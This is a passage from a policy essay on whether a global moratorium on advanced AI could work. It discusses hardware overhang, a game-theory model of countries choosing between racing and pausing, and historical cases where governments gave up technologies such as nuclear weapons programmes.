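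A halt might also end with AI abilities leaping ahead of safety work. Chips would keep improving during a five-year ban on progress in AI, so developers could train far larger models as soon as it ended. Researchers call this hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for other technologies whose steady progress was interrupted from outside and then returned to the old trend in a burst of growth. It found no examples in 21 case studies, several hundred graphs, or technologies that governments had banned and later allowed.

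This is reassuring but not decisive, because few technologies depend as directly on one steadily improving input as AI does on computing. The draft treaty would keep chip factories running, so unused potential could build up. Governments could manage this by raising the training limit in small steps, but they would be in much more danger if the treaty collapsed.

### When stopping serves a country's own interest

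The argument about rivals assumes that each country does best by racing, whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to show that this depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. In the model, two countries each choose once between racing and pausing. A country scores 1 if it reaches superintelligence first and safely, and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. Both score −C in a catastrophe. The model assumes that a winner that paused cannot cause a catastrophe, while a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing one, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

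Take two evenly matched countries, let the winner gain everything (W = 1), and use the model's setting for low technical uncertainty. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, worth 0.5. A country that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to about 82%, and can expect

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

This equals 0.5 when C, the harm from a catastrophe relative to a gain of 1 from winning, is about 1.6. Above that value, each country prefers to pause if the other does too. If the other is racing, a country is better off pausing only when C exceeds about 8.9.

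In the model, the outcome therefore depends on how much the countries fear catastrophe. Both race when C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they can settle on either racing or pausing, depending on whether they trust each other. Above 8.9, both pause regardless of trust. If one country has such a large lead that it would win 95% of the time when both made the same choice, it gains by pausing at any positive value of C, but its rival keeps racing until C reaches about 3.9. The country that is behind must then be more frightened than the leader before both will stop, which counts against Amodei's plan to widen the American lead before negotiating.

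These thresholds are low. Most people would consider extinction more than nine times as bad as winning a technological race is good, so leaders who believed the risk was 15% ought to pause without waiting for a treaty. The simplest explanation for why they have not paused is that they do not believe it. Roussel and colleagues think official concern is rising, and cite open letters, polls and the new safety institutes, but these are weak evidence because none required a government to give up anything important.

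The model also makes a pause look easier than it would be. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real countries choose repeatedly, may be unsure who is ahead, and have politicians who want to win the next election. They expect that adding more countries would make a stable pause less likely. More fundamentally, countries that pause in the model still reach superintelligence, and always safely. The model omits the possibility that a moratorium fails to solve the alignment problem or that secret projects undermine it. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Even so, the model refutes the claim that racing must be in a country's interest.

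### What history can and cannot settle

Some people think the argument is pointless because technology cannot be stopped. *Water Above the Ocean* quotes the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, who compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers "only delay the inevitable". Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. Even if barriers only delay a technology, delay is the purpose of a moratorium. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that much of the debate about AI's future is a philosophical disagreement about the history of technology, which may be why the same past cases convince only one side.

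*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, has the broadest list of such cases. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The Soviet government dropped plans for an early internet. The United States gave up nuclear-powered aircraft and a plan to ring the Earth with half a billion copper needles for radio communication. Edward Teller proposed a bomb with 670,000 times the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

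Critics could object that most of these technologies had little value. Nobody needed Teller's bomb, for example, since much smaller ones could already destroy any city. Maas concedes that governments often gave up a project because they thought it too expensive, unworkable or unnecessary. But he argues that hindsight makes abandoned technologies look less valuable than they were. People forget inventions that nobody built, and assume that anything a government abandoned must have been useless. Abandoning a technology also ends the work that might have improved it. Opponents of geoengineering, for instance, object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they also oppose the experiments that might show it.

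Nuclear weapons are the best answer to the objection, because their military value was never in doubt. By Maas's count, governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and later dropped most of them. Sweden could probably have built a bomb by the late 1950s but gave up in 1968, partly because of the cost and public opposition. These cases show that many governments can decline a powerful weapon. Nuclear weapons still exist, however, and a halt to superintelligence would fail if a single capable country refused to join.

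The case studies that Korzekwa summarises for the research group AI Impacts were chosen because a lot was at stake. Geoengineering might prevent $1–10 trillion of climate damage a year at a thousandth of the cost, yet climate scientists and campaigners have held back even small experiments. Deliberately infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, but medical ethics stood in the way. So strong social norms can block something valuable, at least for a time.

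Korzekwa acknowledges that the main weakness of these examples is that it is unclear who would have made money. A cooler climate benefits everyone, so no company can charge for it, and a vaccine maker earned little extra by finishing a month early. AI companies, by contrast, collect their revenue directly. The other features that Maas associates with past restraint are also weak or missing in AI. The restrained technologies often took a long time to develop, with nothing to sell along the way, and a single institution controlled the work. Human cloning is not a close precedent either, because it has neither large profits nor military uses, although *The Myth of Technological Inevitability* reports that enthusiasts in 1997 were telling everyone to get used to it.

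People have stopped useful technologies before, but there is no example of a worldwide halt to one that was highly profitable, militarily important and without a substitute. Korzekwa adds that even the restraint countries have shown over nuclear power might not be enough for AI. Every cancelled nuclear plant reduces the risk, because two plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, but a single sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger the whole world.
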